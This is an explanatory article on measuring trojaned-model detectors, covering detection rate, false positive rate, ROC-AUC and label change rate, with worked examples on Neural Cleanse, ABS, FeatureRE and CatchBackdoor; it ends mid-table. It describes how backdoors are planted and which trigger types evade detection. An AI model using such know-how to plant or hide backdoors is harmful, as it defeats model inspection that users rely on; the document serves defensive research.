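# Detection rate as a measure of trojaned-model detectors, and the finer measures used when it nears 100%

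## How detection rate is computed, and what happens near 100%

A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine learning model. The model does what its user expects until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it produces the output the attacker wants. Ordinary testing does not reveal the behaviour because ordinary test data does not contain the trigger. Researchers have therefore built detectors, which are programs that examine a whole model and report whether it is trojaned. They usually compare detectors by detection rate, the share of trojaned models that a detector flags. On many standard test sets, several detectors flag all or nearly all of the trojaned models, so the detection rate no longer ranks those detectors.

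### Trojans in images and in text

The usual example is a traffic sign. TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, began with image classifiers, models that sort pictures into classes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluators made the training data. They laid traffic signs over street scenes, put a coloured polygon, the trigger, on some of the signs, and changed the training label of those pictures to a class they chose, the target label. A model trained on the mixture classifies ordinary signs correctly but gives the target label to a sign with the polygon. Some TrojAI triggers work on only one class of sign. Other triggers are colour filters over the whole picture.

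Text works much the same way. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) presents tools for producing trojaned models in bulk. One example script inserts a trigger sentence into positive film reviews, flips the rating, and trains a classifier on the result. Reese and colleagues found that random words make a precise but conspicuous trigger, while a common phrase goes unnoticed but may set off the trojan by accident.

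Wang, Hassan and Akhtar's *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) lists three ways a trojan can reach a user: in training data from a third party, through an outside computing service that runs the training, or inside a finished model that the user downloads. Someone who downloads a finished model often has no access to its training data and has never seen the trigger, so they can inspect only the model itself.

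Model-level detectors are built for that situation, and only they are considered here. The phrase "trojan detection" also covers detectors that screen what users send to a model already in service, which *TED++* (2025), a paper on one such method, compares to a firewall. Other detectors look for poisoned examples in a dataset so that they can be removed. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) draw the same division in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, an account of a 2022 competition, and add that a model-level detector has to work without any input that contains the trigger. The percentage of inputs caught and the percentage of models caught can both be called the detection rate, but they are different quantities.

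### Where the ground truth comes from

To score a detector, an evaluator needs a model pool, which is a set of trojaned and clean models whose status is certain. To be certain, evaluators make the models themselves, planting a trojan in some and training the others without one. They record each model's status as the ground truth. A typical pool is *image-classification-jun2020*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as the first image round of TrojAI. It holds 1,000 classifiers of made-up traffic signs, half of them trojaned, and each comes with a file containing an integer that gives its status. Another 100 models stay on NIST's server, where contestants can submit a detector but cannot inspect the models.

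Planting a trojan does not always work, so evaluators run two checks on each model. On normal inputs it should perform as its user expects. On inputs with the trigger it should produce the attacker's output often enough, and the measure of "often enough" is the attack success rate (ASR), which *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) defines as a simple proportion:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

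Evaluators set high standards for the trojaned models they use. Karra and colleagues trained 2,160 classifiers of handwritten digits, fifteen for each of 144 combinations of settings, all meant to read a 4 as a 5 when the trigger was present. They kept only models that scored at least 95% both with and without the trigger. All fifteen models passed for some combinations, but none passed for one of them. Mazeika and colleagues required an ASR above 97% from the trojaned networks that contestants submitted. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), a paper on a detector for models whose internals the user cannot see, reports an ASR above 98% for its trojaned models before it tests any detector on them. *Cassandra* (2020) reports that the trojaned models in the early NIST pools had very high attack success rates and were about as accurate on clean images as the clean models.

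Many models are never included in a pool. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models that TrojAI released over its life and another 28,235 left over. NIST has also released the leftover models, in a collection called *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, with a warning about their quality, because some were spares and others did not meet the criteria for accuracy or ASR.

Both checks matter for the detection rate. If the trojan does not work, the model is still labelled trojaned, and a detector that rightly passes it is scored as missing a trojan. Low clean accuracy can lead to false positives, because a model that keeps mistaking one class for another looks much like a trojaned model from outside. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme, and many of them turned out to be ordinary classification errors. But because of these checks, the detection rate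 describes only trojans that work almost every time, and a real attacker might settle for a less reliable one.

Even with the checks, ground truth is not perfect. NIST found a bug in its own trigger code. As a result, four models in the first training set and two of the 100 on the server were labeled "poisoned" but contained no trigger. Models labeled "clean" can also have what Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". These are flaws that a model learns from accidental regularities in its training data, such as cows always standing on grass, and that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. The "clean" label means only that nobody planted a trojan, so a detector that flags a clean model for a natural trojan is given a false positive even though the flaw is real.

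### From verdicts to percentages

A detector's verdicts on a pool come down to four counts. Write $TP$ for the trojaned models it flags and $FN$ for the trojaned models it misses; $FP$ for the clean models it flags and $TN$ for the clean models it passes. Then

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FN+FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

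*CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which presents a detector of that name, defines the detection rate as $N_{Tro}/N_{models}$, the number of trojaned models a method detects divided by the number that are actually trojaned. Statisticians call this the true positive rate. The formula doesn't count clean models, so a program that flags every model it receives has a detection rate of 100%. The figure therefore means little without a false positive rate. Some experiments can't provide one because they include no clean models. For example, Karra and colleagues ran the detector Neural Cleanse on their digit classifiers, all of which were trojaned, and it flagged about 18%.

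Most detectors compute a score $s$ for each model, which is higher the more suspicious the model looks, and flag the model if $s$ reaches a threshold $t$. Lowering $t$ can only add to the models flagged, whether trojaned or clean, so neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate can fall. Both rates are 100% when $t$ is below every score and zero when it is above every score. A published detection rate is measured at one value of $t$ between these extremes.

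The choice of threshold matters more when the gap between the scores of clean and trojaned models is small. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) presents a detector that uses trigger inversion, which means it searches for an input pattern that makes the model behave as if triggered. It gives suspicious models low scores. In one setting, the clean models scored between 4.85 and 5.04 and the trojaned ones between 0 and 0.011, so any threshold between 0.011 and 4.85 separates them without error. In the same setting, Neural Cleanse, which gives suspicious models high scores, scored the clean models between 0.73 and 23.30 and the trojaned ones between 11.64 and 71.08. Because these ranges overlap, any threshold misclassifies at least one model, and the evaluator has to decide whether to accept missed trojaned models or false alarms.

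The area under the ROC curve, ROC-AUC, removes the threshold from the comparison. The ROC curve plots detection rate against false positive rate for every possible $t$. The area beneath it has a plainer meaning, which Mazeika and colleagues also give: it is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With $n_T$ trojaned and $n_C$ clean models, an evaluator can compute it by comparing every possible pair:

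$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the trojaned model scores higher}}{n_T \times n_C}$$

Ties count as half a pair. A detector that scores at random gets about 50%, and one that ranks every trojaned model above every clean model gets 100%.

TrojAI's organisers adopted ROC-AUC after trying other measures. Reese and colleagues write that early detectors were often right when their output probabilities were thresholded at 0.5, but the probabilities were badly calibrated, which lowered teams' scores on the measure used at first. ROC-AUC ignores calibration, so it cannot help a user pick a threshold, and a detector with a perfect ROC-AUC will still give bad verdicts if its threshold is set wrongly.

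### A pool of fifty and fifty

Jin and colleagues generated 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, and *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* uses a pool of the same size. Suppose that, on such a pool, detector A flags all 50 trojaned models and 5 of the clean ones, while detector B flags 49 trojaned models and no clean ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned models flagged | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
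| Clean models flagged | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 99% |
| Precision in this pool | 91% | 100% |

A ranks first by detection rate, but B ranks first by accuracy, and by a wider margin. Both rankings are correct, and they differ because detection rate counts only missed trojans as errors, while accuracy gives missed trojans and false alarms equal weight. ROC-AUC cannot be calculated from these counts because it depends on the scores behind the verdicts. If A used a threshold of 0.5 and gave its five false alarms a score of 0.6 and every trojaned model 0.9 or more, its ROC-AUC would be 100%, and raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove the false alarms without missing any trojans.

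It is therefore useful to check which measure a paper reports. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) evaluates detectors on TrojAI models by accuracy and scanning time, and does not report a detection rate. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* has a table of final "accuracy", but its values are F1-scores, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

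The 91% precision of detector A needs a warning of its own, because it depends on the make-up of the pool. Half the models in this pool are trojaned, as in the first NIST round, and a user who downloads models from a public site presumably faces a much smaller share. If the share of trojaned models is $\pi$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

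If 1% of 10,000 models are trojaned, detector A flags all 100 trojaned models and also 10% of the 9,900 clean ones, or 990. About 9% of its 1,090 alarms are true. The detector is unchanged, but there are far more clean models for it to flag by mistake. For half of its alarms to be true, A would need a false positive rate of about 1%. A pool with 50 clean models is too small to measure that rate, because a single false alarm is 2%.

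Detector B raised no false alarms on 50 clean models, but this is weak evidence that its false-alarm rate is zero. A detector that flags 7% of clean models in the long run has about a one in forty chance of flagging none in a sample of 50. If B's rate were 7%, only about 12% of its alarms in the larger population would be true.

### Why 49 and 50 are the same score

A detector's true detection rate is the share it would flag of all the trojaned models that the evaluator's recipe could produce. If that rate is $p$ and the pool's 50 trojaned models are independent draws from these, the chance of catching all 50 is $p^{50}$. A detector with $p = 98\%$, which misses one trojaned model in fifty on average, therefore has a 36% chance of a perfect score.

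A two-sided 95% interval makes this exact. Its lower end is the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$p^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.93$$

A score of 50 out of 50 is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 93% up. For 49 out of 50, the interval runs from about 89% to 99.9%, so the two intervals overlap almost entirely.

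Because A and B were tested on the same 50 models, they can be compared model by model. This is a sharper comparison than two separate intervals, but it still doesn't show that one detector is better. They disagree on only one trojaned model, and if they were equally good, that disagreement would be as likely to favor A as B. Significance at the conventional 5% level would require at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. The chance of that between equal detectors is $2 \times 0.5^6$, or about 3%, compared with 6% for five. A perfect score here is therefore significantly better only than that of a detector that caught 44 or fewer trojaned models.

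More models narrow the interval, but slowly. A detector has to catch 368 trojaned models without a miss to raise the lower end to 99%. With 500, as in the first NIST training set, a perfect score puts the lower end at about 99.3%. At this level, errors in the ground truth begin to matter as much as the detectors do. If half of the 100 models on NIST's server are labeled "poisoned", a flawless detector would score 48 out of 50, or 96%, because the two that contain no trigger would count as misses. A detector could score higher only by wrongly flagging one of those two.

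The interval accounts only for sampling error. It applies to new trojaned models only if they are made the same way as those in the pool, with the same kind of trigger planted by the same method. The detection rate depends on the pool as well as the detector, so a high rate for Neural Cleanse on another pool would not contradict the 18% that Karra and colleagues measured on digit classifiers with small, simple triggers.

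A measure is saturated when most methods score so near its maximum that it cannot rank them. Jin and colleagues found that detection rates "could reach nearly 100% in most cases" in their comparison, so for part of the evaluation they used the label change rate, the share of a detector's generated inputs that the model assigns to one suspected target label. ROC-AUC also saturates. The top two entries in the detection track of Mazeika and colleagues' competition scored 99.98 and 99.96. The test set had about 1,000 networks. If half were trojaned, there would be 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, and the two entries would differ by 50 pairs. A single trojaned network ranked below 50 clean ones would account for that difference.

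When detection rates approach 100%, evaluators can record something finer than a yes or no for each model, such as how often the trigger that a detector reconstructs sets off the trojan. Alternatively, they can keep the yes-or-no measure and build a new pool of models with trojans that existing detectors miss more often.

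## Neural Cleanse and ABS: early detectors with near-perfect scores

Neural Cleanse and ABS, both published in 2019, look for a trojan by trying to reconstruct its trigger. Both scored close to 100% on the models used in their original tests. Later papers use them as baselines, as Jin and colleagues do when they compare CatchBackdoor with both by label change rate. Other researchers have since re-tested early detectors on far larger pools of models. The original results show how a detector can score near 100% on one pool and miss most of the trojans in another.

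### Neural Cleanse: the smallest pattern for each label

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, look for triggers that work on every input. If a small patch makes a model read every traffic sign as a speed limit, a small change is enough to move any picture to that label. Moving any picture to a label that nobody has attacked takes a larger change, because the change has to outweigh what the picture really shows. The program measures the smallest change that works for each label and looks for a label that needs a much smaller change than the others.

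The user supplies the model and some correctly labelled clean images. A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern of colours $\Delta$, and a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Stamping it on an image $x$ gives

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $i,j$ is the pixel and $c$ the colour channel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and a value of 0 leaves it alone. Fractional values have no counterpart in a real sticker, but they let the program improve the mask gradually by gradient descent. For a label $y_t$, it solves

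$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{over the clean images } x$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is a loss that is small when the model assigns high probability to $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values (the L1 norm), roughly the number of pixels covered. A larger weight $\lambda$ favors a smaller pattern. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the model still classifies more than 99% of the clean images as $y_t$ when the pattern is applied.

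One search per label yields one pattern size $L_t$ per label. The program then scores how far each size lies from the median:

$$\text{anomaly index}_t = \frac{|L_t - \text{median}(L)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal curve. The program flags a label if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. It classifies the model as trojaned if it flags at least one label.

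Suppose a ten-label model has pattern sizes of 15, 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 86, 90 and 95. The median is 79 and the MAD is 8, so the denominator is about 11.9. The label with size 15 has an index of 5.4, and every other label's index is below 1.5. If the attacker had used a bigger trigger and the smallest size were 60 instead of 15, that label's index would be 1.6 and the model would pass.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this on six trojaned models. They made four themselves by poisoning the training data. One of these read digits, one read traffic signs and two recognised faces. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers that earlier researchers had trojaned by choosing a few neurons and designing a trigger to excite them. Those triggers covered 7% of the image. ASR ranged from 97.0% to 99.9%. All six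 trojaned models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2.

That is a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, but on only six trojaned models and five clean ones, since the two borrowed models share one clean original. By the same calculation as for the pool of fifty, these results are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54% and a true false positive rate as high as 52%.

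The results were less accurate at the level of individual labels. In one trojaned face model with 1,283 labels, the program flagged the right label and 23 wrong ones. That isn't surprising, because if pattern sizes followed a normal curve, about 29 wrong labels would fall below the cut-off by chance. These errors don't affect the detection rate, which counts only whether a trojaned model was flagged.

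### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) looks for hints inside the model before searching for a trigger. Its name, short for artificial brain stimulation, comes from the practice of applying current to a brain and observing the effect. ABS runs a clean image through the network, holds every other neuron in a layer at its observed value, and varies one neuron's activation while recording the score of each output label. In the paper's example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture. Raising it to about 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, whatever the picture shows.

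Many ordinary neurons also raise a label's score, so ABS ranks neurons to favour trojaned ones. For each neuron and label, it takes the smallest rise in the label's score across all images from other classes, because a trigger should work on all of them. It then subtracts the second-largest label's rise from the largest, because a neuron for a common visual feature tends to raise the scores of several labels. ABS passes the ten highest-ranked neurons to the next stage.

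A large jump still proves little if no real input can produce the activation that causes it. ABS therefore searches for a patch that excites the suspect neuron and leaves its neighbours alone, by minimising

$$\text{cost} = w_1 f_2 - w_2 f_1 + w_3\,|m|$$

where $f_1$ is the activation of the suspect neuron, $f_2$ is the change in the other neurons of its layer, $|m|$ is the mask size and the $w$'s are weights. A heavy penalty applies if the mask exceeds a set maximum. In a clean model the search usually fails, because the same parts of the image drive many neurons together. For triggers that are photo filters, ABS searches for a simple transformation of the whole image instead of a patch.

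ABS uses 30% of the supplied images for this search and tests the result on the rest. The test gives the measure that Liu and colleagues introduced, the reverse-engineered attack success rate:

$$\text{REASR} = \frac{\text{test images that the reconstructed trigger sends to the target label}}{\text{all test images}}$$

ASR is calculated the same way but with the attacker's real trigger. ABS also computes REASR for 100 randomly chosen neurons and flags the model as trojaned if a suspect neuron's score is an outlier compared with theirs.

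ABS was tested on far more models than Neural Cleanse, with 177 trojaned and 144 clean models covering seven architectures and six datasets. Most of the models classified small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) or traffic signs. The triggers included five patches, two faint patterns spread over the image and two photo filters. REASR was between 90% and 100% for nearly all the trojaned models. The lowest was 77%, for a model that locates traffic signs and had a picture of a bomb as its trigger.

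Within each dataset, clean models scored lower than trojaned ones, but not always by much. The highest REASR among the clean traffic-sign classifiers was 65%, and two clean CIFAR-10 models of one architecture reached 80%. No single cut-off sorts the whole pool correctly, because a trojaned model in another dataset scored 77%. Liu and colleagues published these raw scores because the final verdicts depend on settings, so the main pool has no count of flagged models and, strictly speaking, no detection rate or false positive rate.

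The ABS paper reports a "detection rate" above 90% in most cases. But in its comparison with Neural Cleanse, the figure for ABS is an average REASR, while that for Neural Cleanse is the share of trojaned models in which it named the right target label. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, ABS scores 98% and Neural Cleanse 67% on trojans triggered by patches or faint patterns. ABS may well have been the better detector there, because all its trojaned groups scored at least 90% and no clean model exceeded 80%. Since the 98% is an average REASR and not the share of trojaned models detected, ABS may have missed none of them.

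REASR was also a coarse measure in this experiment. ABS received one image per label, which is at most ten test images for CIFAR-10. A single model's score could therefore change only in steps of ten percentage points or more, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 69% for the trigger.

### Why the scores were so high

Both pools consisted mostly of trojans that the detectors were designed to find. The trigger was usually a fixed patch that worked on pictures of every class, led to one target label, and almost never failed. Apart from the large ImageNet models, the trojaned models that Liu and colleagues trained had average ASRs above 96%. Reliable triggers are especially easy for Neural Cleanse to detect, because it searches for a pattern that sends 99% of the images to a given label. A trojan that worked on only 60% of them would presumably need a larger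 pattern to reach 99%, and would stand out less.

Neural Cleanse misses triggers above a certain size, and that limit varies between models. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on their traffic-sign model beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the anomaly index fell below the detection threshold. The limit was 39% on a face model with 1,283 labels, because clean labels there need larger patterns and a big trigger is still small by comparison. Liu and colleagues found a much lower limit on a CIFAR-10 model. Neural Cleanse caught every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none of the larger ones. Most of the triggers in their main pool covered about 6%.

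ABS makes its own assumption about trigger size by setting a maximum for the mask. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues set it to 6% of the image, roughly the size of the triggers they planted. With that setting, REASR dropped to 33% for a trigger that covered 14% of the image. Raising the maximum to 25% brought REASR back to 100%, but a real user would not know what size to allow for. ABS also assumes that a single neuron is enough to reveal the trojan. When Liu and colleagues trained models to spread the behaviour over several neurons, ABS still caught them, but it had to examine 40 candidates instead of ten.

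The number of target labels matters because the anomaly index compares labels with one another. When Wang, Yao and colleagues gave more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels a trigger each, small patterns were no longer unusual and the outlier test failed, though the search still recovered every trigger.

The standard search is poorly suited to a trigger that works on only one class, because it looks for a pattern that changes the label of every image to the target label. Wang, Yao and colleagues could handle a digit model with such a trigger only by searching every pair of source and target labels, which for a model with 43 labels means 1,806 searches instead of 43. This limitation is probably much of the reason Neural Cleanse scored only 18% in tests by Karra and colleagues, whose triggers were meant to work only on pictures of a 4.

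### Triggers that are not patches

By 2022 attackers had triggers with no fixed pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, tested detectors on three of them. One is a photo filter. Another, WaNet, bends the whole image slightly, so the changed pixels depend on the picture. The third, the input-aware attack, uses a generator to make a new trigger for each image. For each kind of trigger, and for ordinary patches, they trained 20 trojaned CIFAR-10 models and compared them with 20 clean ones. They ran ABS, three other trigger inversion programs (DeepInspect, TABOR and K-Arm) and their own detector, FeatureRE. The table gives the number of trojaned models each detector found.

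| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Photo filter | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| WaNet | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Input-aware | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The detection rate cannot rank these five detectors on patches, but the same measure separates them easily on the other triggers. ABS raised no false alarms in any row, so all its errors were missed trojans. Its drop from 18 to 13 on filters could be luck, since two equally detectable groups of 20 would differ by that much about one time in eight, but the drop to 3 is too large to be luck.

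FeatureRE looks for regularity in the network's internal activations, which the authors call features. However different two triggered images look, a trojaned model has to recognise the trigger in both, and Wang, Mei and colleagues found that some neurons in the last convolutional layer take nearly the same values whenever it is present. They split the model into a part $A$, up to that layer, and a part $B$, the rest. If $a = A(x)$ are the features of a clean image, FeatureRE solves

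$$\min_{F,m}\; \ell\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $m$ is now a mask over features, $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication, and $F$ is a small network that alters images. The values $t$ are the average masked features of the altered images. The search is constrained so that each altered image resembles the original, the masked features vary little from one altered image to another, and the mask stays small. FeatureRE classifies the model as trojaned if pasting $t$ into the features of clean images produces the target label more than 80% of the time. This rate is in effect a REASR measured inside the network.

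FeatureRE made one false alarm among the 20 clean models in each row. It also assumes that trojan features are separate from ordinary ones. When Wang, Mei and colleagues trained patch models to mix the two, FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The mixing lowered the models' own accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%, and their ASR to 94%.

A threshold-free score would not have predicted these failures. *Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) reported a ROC-AUC close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits for a detector that learns from example models. When Wang, Mei and colleagues ran that detector on 20 WaNet models, it detected only one of them.

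### A working trigger and the planted trigger

REASR measures how well the reconstructed trigger works, input by input, which a verdict does not. It does not show that anyone planted the trigger, since two clean CIFAR-10 models also reached 80%. In high-scoring clean models, Liu and colleagues found reconstructed triggers shaped like antlers, which made the models classify other pictures as "deer". Most deer in the training images have antlers, and the models had learned to rely on them. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a later Purdue dissertation that includes ABS, adds a method for telling planted features from natural ones.

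The score also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 models from a public collection without knowing whether any were trojaned. Among the 15 that guess a person's age group from eight options, one had a REASR of 88% and the rest were between 11% and 57%, so they called that model suspicious. Among the 15 that guess gender, scores ranged from 55% to 86%, so a REASR of 80%, which would be alarming for an age model, would be unremarkable.

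Even in a model known to be trojaned, a reconstructed trigger can work without resembling the real one. Every trigger that Wang, Yao and colleagues reconstructed succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, slightly more than the originals did. For the models trojaned with a white square, the reconstructions also appeared in the same corner as the originals. In one of the borrowed face models, however, the planted square had a mask size of 3,481, while the reconstruction had a mask size of 311 and sat elsewhere in the image. The two triggers also relied on largely different neurons. When the researchers tried to repair the model by removing 30% of its neurons, starting with those the reconstruction used most, the reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10%, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87% of images. Someone who checked the repair by REASR alone would have wrongly concluded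 that it had succeeded.

*TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which put 12 attacks and 15 defences, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, on one platform, found the same thing more widely. Detectors that inspect models often recovered triggers that overlapped with the planted ones but were not identical to them. The paper also criticises evaluations for often using "simple, macro-level metrics". For example, most studies measure attacks by ASR and the loss of accuracy on clean inputs, which do not show how far an attack can trade one for the other.

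The platform has six measures for attacks and ten for defences. One of the six, trojan misclassification confidence, is the model's average confidence in the target label on inputs where the attack succeeds. Two trojans can both have an ASR of 100% even if this average is 55% for one model and 99% for the other. Detection rate hides similar differences, since Neural Cleanse counts a model with an anomaly index of 2.1 and a model with an index of 5 as one detection each.

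## CatchBackdoor: replacing detection rate with label change rate

In a December 2021 preprint, Jin and colleagues compared CatchBackdoor with older detectors. They defined detection rate, which is based on yes-or-no verdicts, but because most scores could come close to 100%, they used label change rate (LCR) instead "for a fair comparison". They withdrew the preprint in February 2023 and posted a new version in July 2024, which appeared at that year's European Conference on Computer Vision. The 2024 version drops detection rate and lists only the model's accuracy, the ASR and LCR as metrics.

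LCR shows the margin by which a model is judged trojaned or clean, which the verdict alone does not. But CatchBackdoor also uses LCR to reach its own verdicts, and the other detectors in the comparison use different measures.

### From a seed image to a suspected trigger

Neural Cleanse and ABS both depend on the trigger's size. Jin and colleagues tried to avoid this by looking for the trojan's path through the network, whatever the trigger looks like.

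CatchBackdoor starts from a seed, which is either a clean image or random noise. It runs the seed through the model and calculates a contribution for each neuron $n$:

$$\xi_n(x) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x,y)}{\partial \varphi_n(x)}$$

Here $\varphi_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss for the label $y$. If the contribution is large, a small change in that neuron would change the prediction a lot. The program picks the neurons with the largest contributions in each layer, three by default, and links them from layer to layer to form the benign path.

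The next step is fuzzing, which in software testing means trying many altered inputs until a program fails. CatchBackdoor repeatedly increases the contributions of the neurons on the current path, finds the new path, and records which neurons recur. The most frequent ones form what Jin and colleagues call the critical trojan path. In their example, the seed is a handwritten 0 and the trojan's target label is 9. By the eighth round, one neuron on the main path had changed, but the model still classified the image as a 0. After 30 rounds, the main path matched the one the real trigger activates, and the model classified the image as a 9.

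The program then works back from the path to the pixels. It takes the derivative of the path with respect to the image, which gives a pattern $t$, and adds it to the seed:

$$x_t = \min(\max(x + \mu t,\ 0),\ 255)$$

The factor $\mu$, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the pattern, and the limits keep each pixel in the valid range. Every seed gets its own pattern, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a single pattern that works on all images.

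Jin and colleagues give some evidence that paths affect predictions. In a digit classifier, they replaced the strongest path of an image's own class with that of another class, and the prediction changed to the other class for 86% to 97% of images, depending on the class. Replacing the path with random neurons had this effect only about 10% of the time. The evidence that fuzzing finds the trojan's path is less complete. The overlap between the path fuzzing found and the trojan's path (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either) levelled off at about 0.6 after 35 rounds.

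### The formula and the 50% threshold

For $N$ generated inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a model $F$, the label change rate is the share that goes to the most common predicted label:

$$\text{LCR} = \max_c \frac{\text{number of generated inputs with } F(x_i) = c}{N}$$

CatchBackdoor classifies a model as trojaned if its LCR is above 50%, and reports the label $c$ as the target. If the model predicts "9" for 430 of 500 generated inputs, the LCR is 86% and the suspected target label is 9.

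Jin and colleagues chose the threshold with 50 trojaned and 50 clean models, generating 1,000 inputs for each. The clean models scored below 50% and most of the trojaned ones well above it. They also plot an "AUC" for each threshold and find that it is usually above 0.9 for thresholds between 40% and 60%. An ordinary ROC-AUC covers all thresholds at once, so this figure presumably comes from the verdicts at one threshold. In that case the ROC curve has a single corner, and the area under it is

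$$\frac{1 + \text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{2}$$

With 50 models of each kind, a value above 0.9 is a good result, but it still allows up to nine wrong verdicts in 100.

The name "label change rate" is slightly misleading, because the formula also counts images whose seed already had label $c$. With ten equally common labels, a detector that changed nothing would score about 10% on an accurate model. With two labels, the more common prediction always accounts for at least half the inputs, so no model could score below 50% and the threshold would be useless. Jin and colleagues nevertheless tested 100 public models that predict gender and 100 that predict age, and describe most of the scores as low. They may have counted only actual label changes in that test.

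The formula also assumes a single target label, but the Marksman attack can make a model give an image any label the attacker chooses. CatchBackdoor failed to detect this attack in a model trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, while two rival methods reached LCRs of 54% and 56%. Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to the several trojan paths that such an attack creates. Even if every generated input triggered such a trojan, the predictions could be spread over so many labels that no label received half of them.

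### Two detectors with the same detection rate

Suppose detectors C and D each examine the same ten trojaned models and obtain these LCRs:

| | LCR on each of ten trojaned models (%) | Mean LCR | Flagged at 50% | Flagged at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 88, 89, 90, 91, 92, 92, 93, 94, 95, 96 | 92% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Detector D | 54, 56, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66, 68, 70 | 62% | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

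Detectors C and D both have a detection rate of 100% at the usual threshold, but their mean LCRs differ by 30 points. If a new kind of trojan lowered every LCR by 15 points, C would still flag all ten models, while D would flag only three.

However, the mean cannot replace the detection rate. The mean would also be 62% if seven of the ten models scored 46% and the other three about 99%, and D would then miss seven trojans. Readers need the individual scores, or at least the detection rate alongside the mean.

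### Where the ceiling was

One table in the 2021 preprint gives both measures for ten combinations of model and attack. CatchBackdoor's detection rate is 100% for all ten, while its LCR is about 85%. Detection rate was clearly no longer informative for CatchBackdoor on these trojans.

On LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, Jin and colleagues report mean label change rates (LCRs) of 93% for CatchBackdoor, 74% for ABS and 37% for Neural Cleanse against a blending attack, which spreads its changes over the whole image. If a model counts as detected when its LCR exceeds 50%, a mean of 37% implies that Neural Cleanse detected fewer than 74% of the models, even if all the others scored zero. Its mean LCR stays below 50% on other stealthy attacks too, so whether detection rates neared 100% depended on the attack. On the harder attacks, detection rate would probably have separated Neural Cleanse from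 CatchBackdoor, but the preprint's comparison doesn't give the baselines' detection rates beside their LCRs.

In the 2024 version, Jin and colleagues compare CatchBackdoor with eight baselines on seven models and eleven attacks. This gives 74 combinations rather than 77 because one attack does not work on greyscale digits. If a method cannot detect the trojan, they print "N" instead of an LCR. The counts below exclude combinations marked "N". BadNets is the standard patch attack, Hidden trigger is a blending attack, and ABE (adversarial backdoor embedding) is an attack designed to evade detectors.

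| Detector | BadNets | Hidden trigger | ABE | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 39 of 74 |
| TABOR | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 44 of 74 |
| TND | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 53 of 74 |
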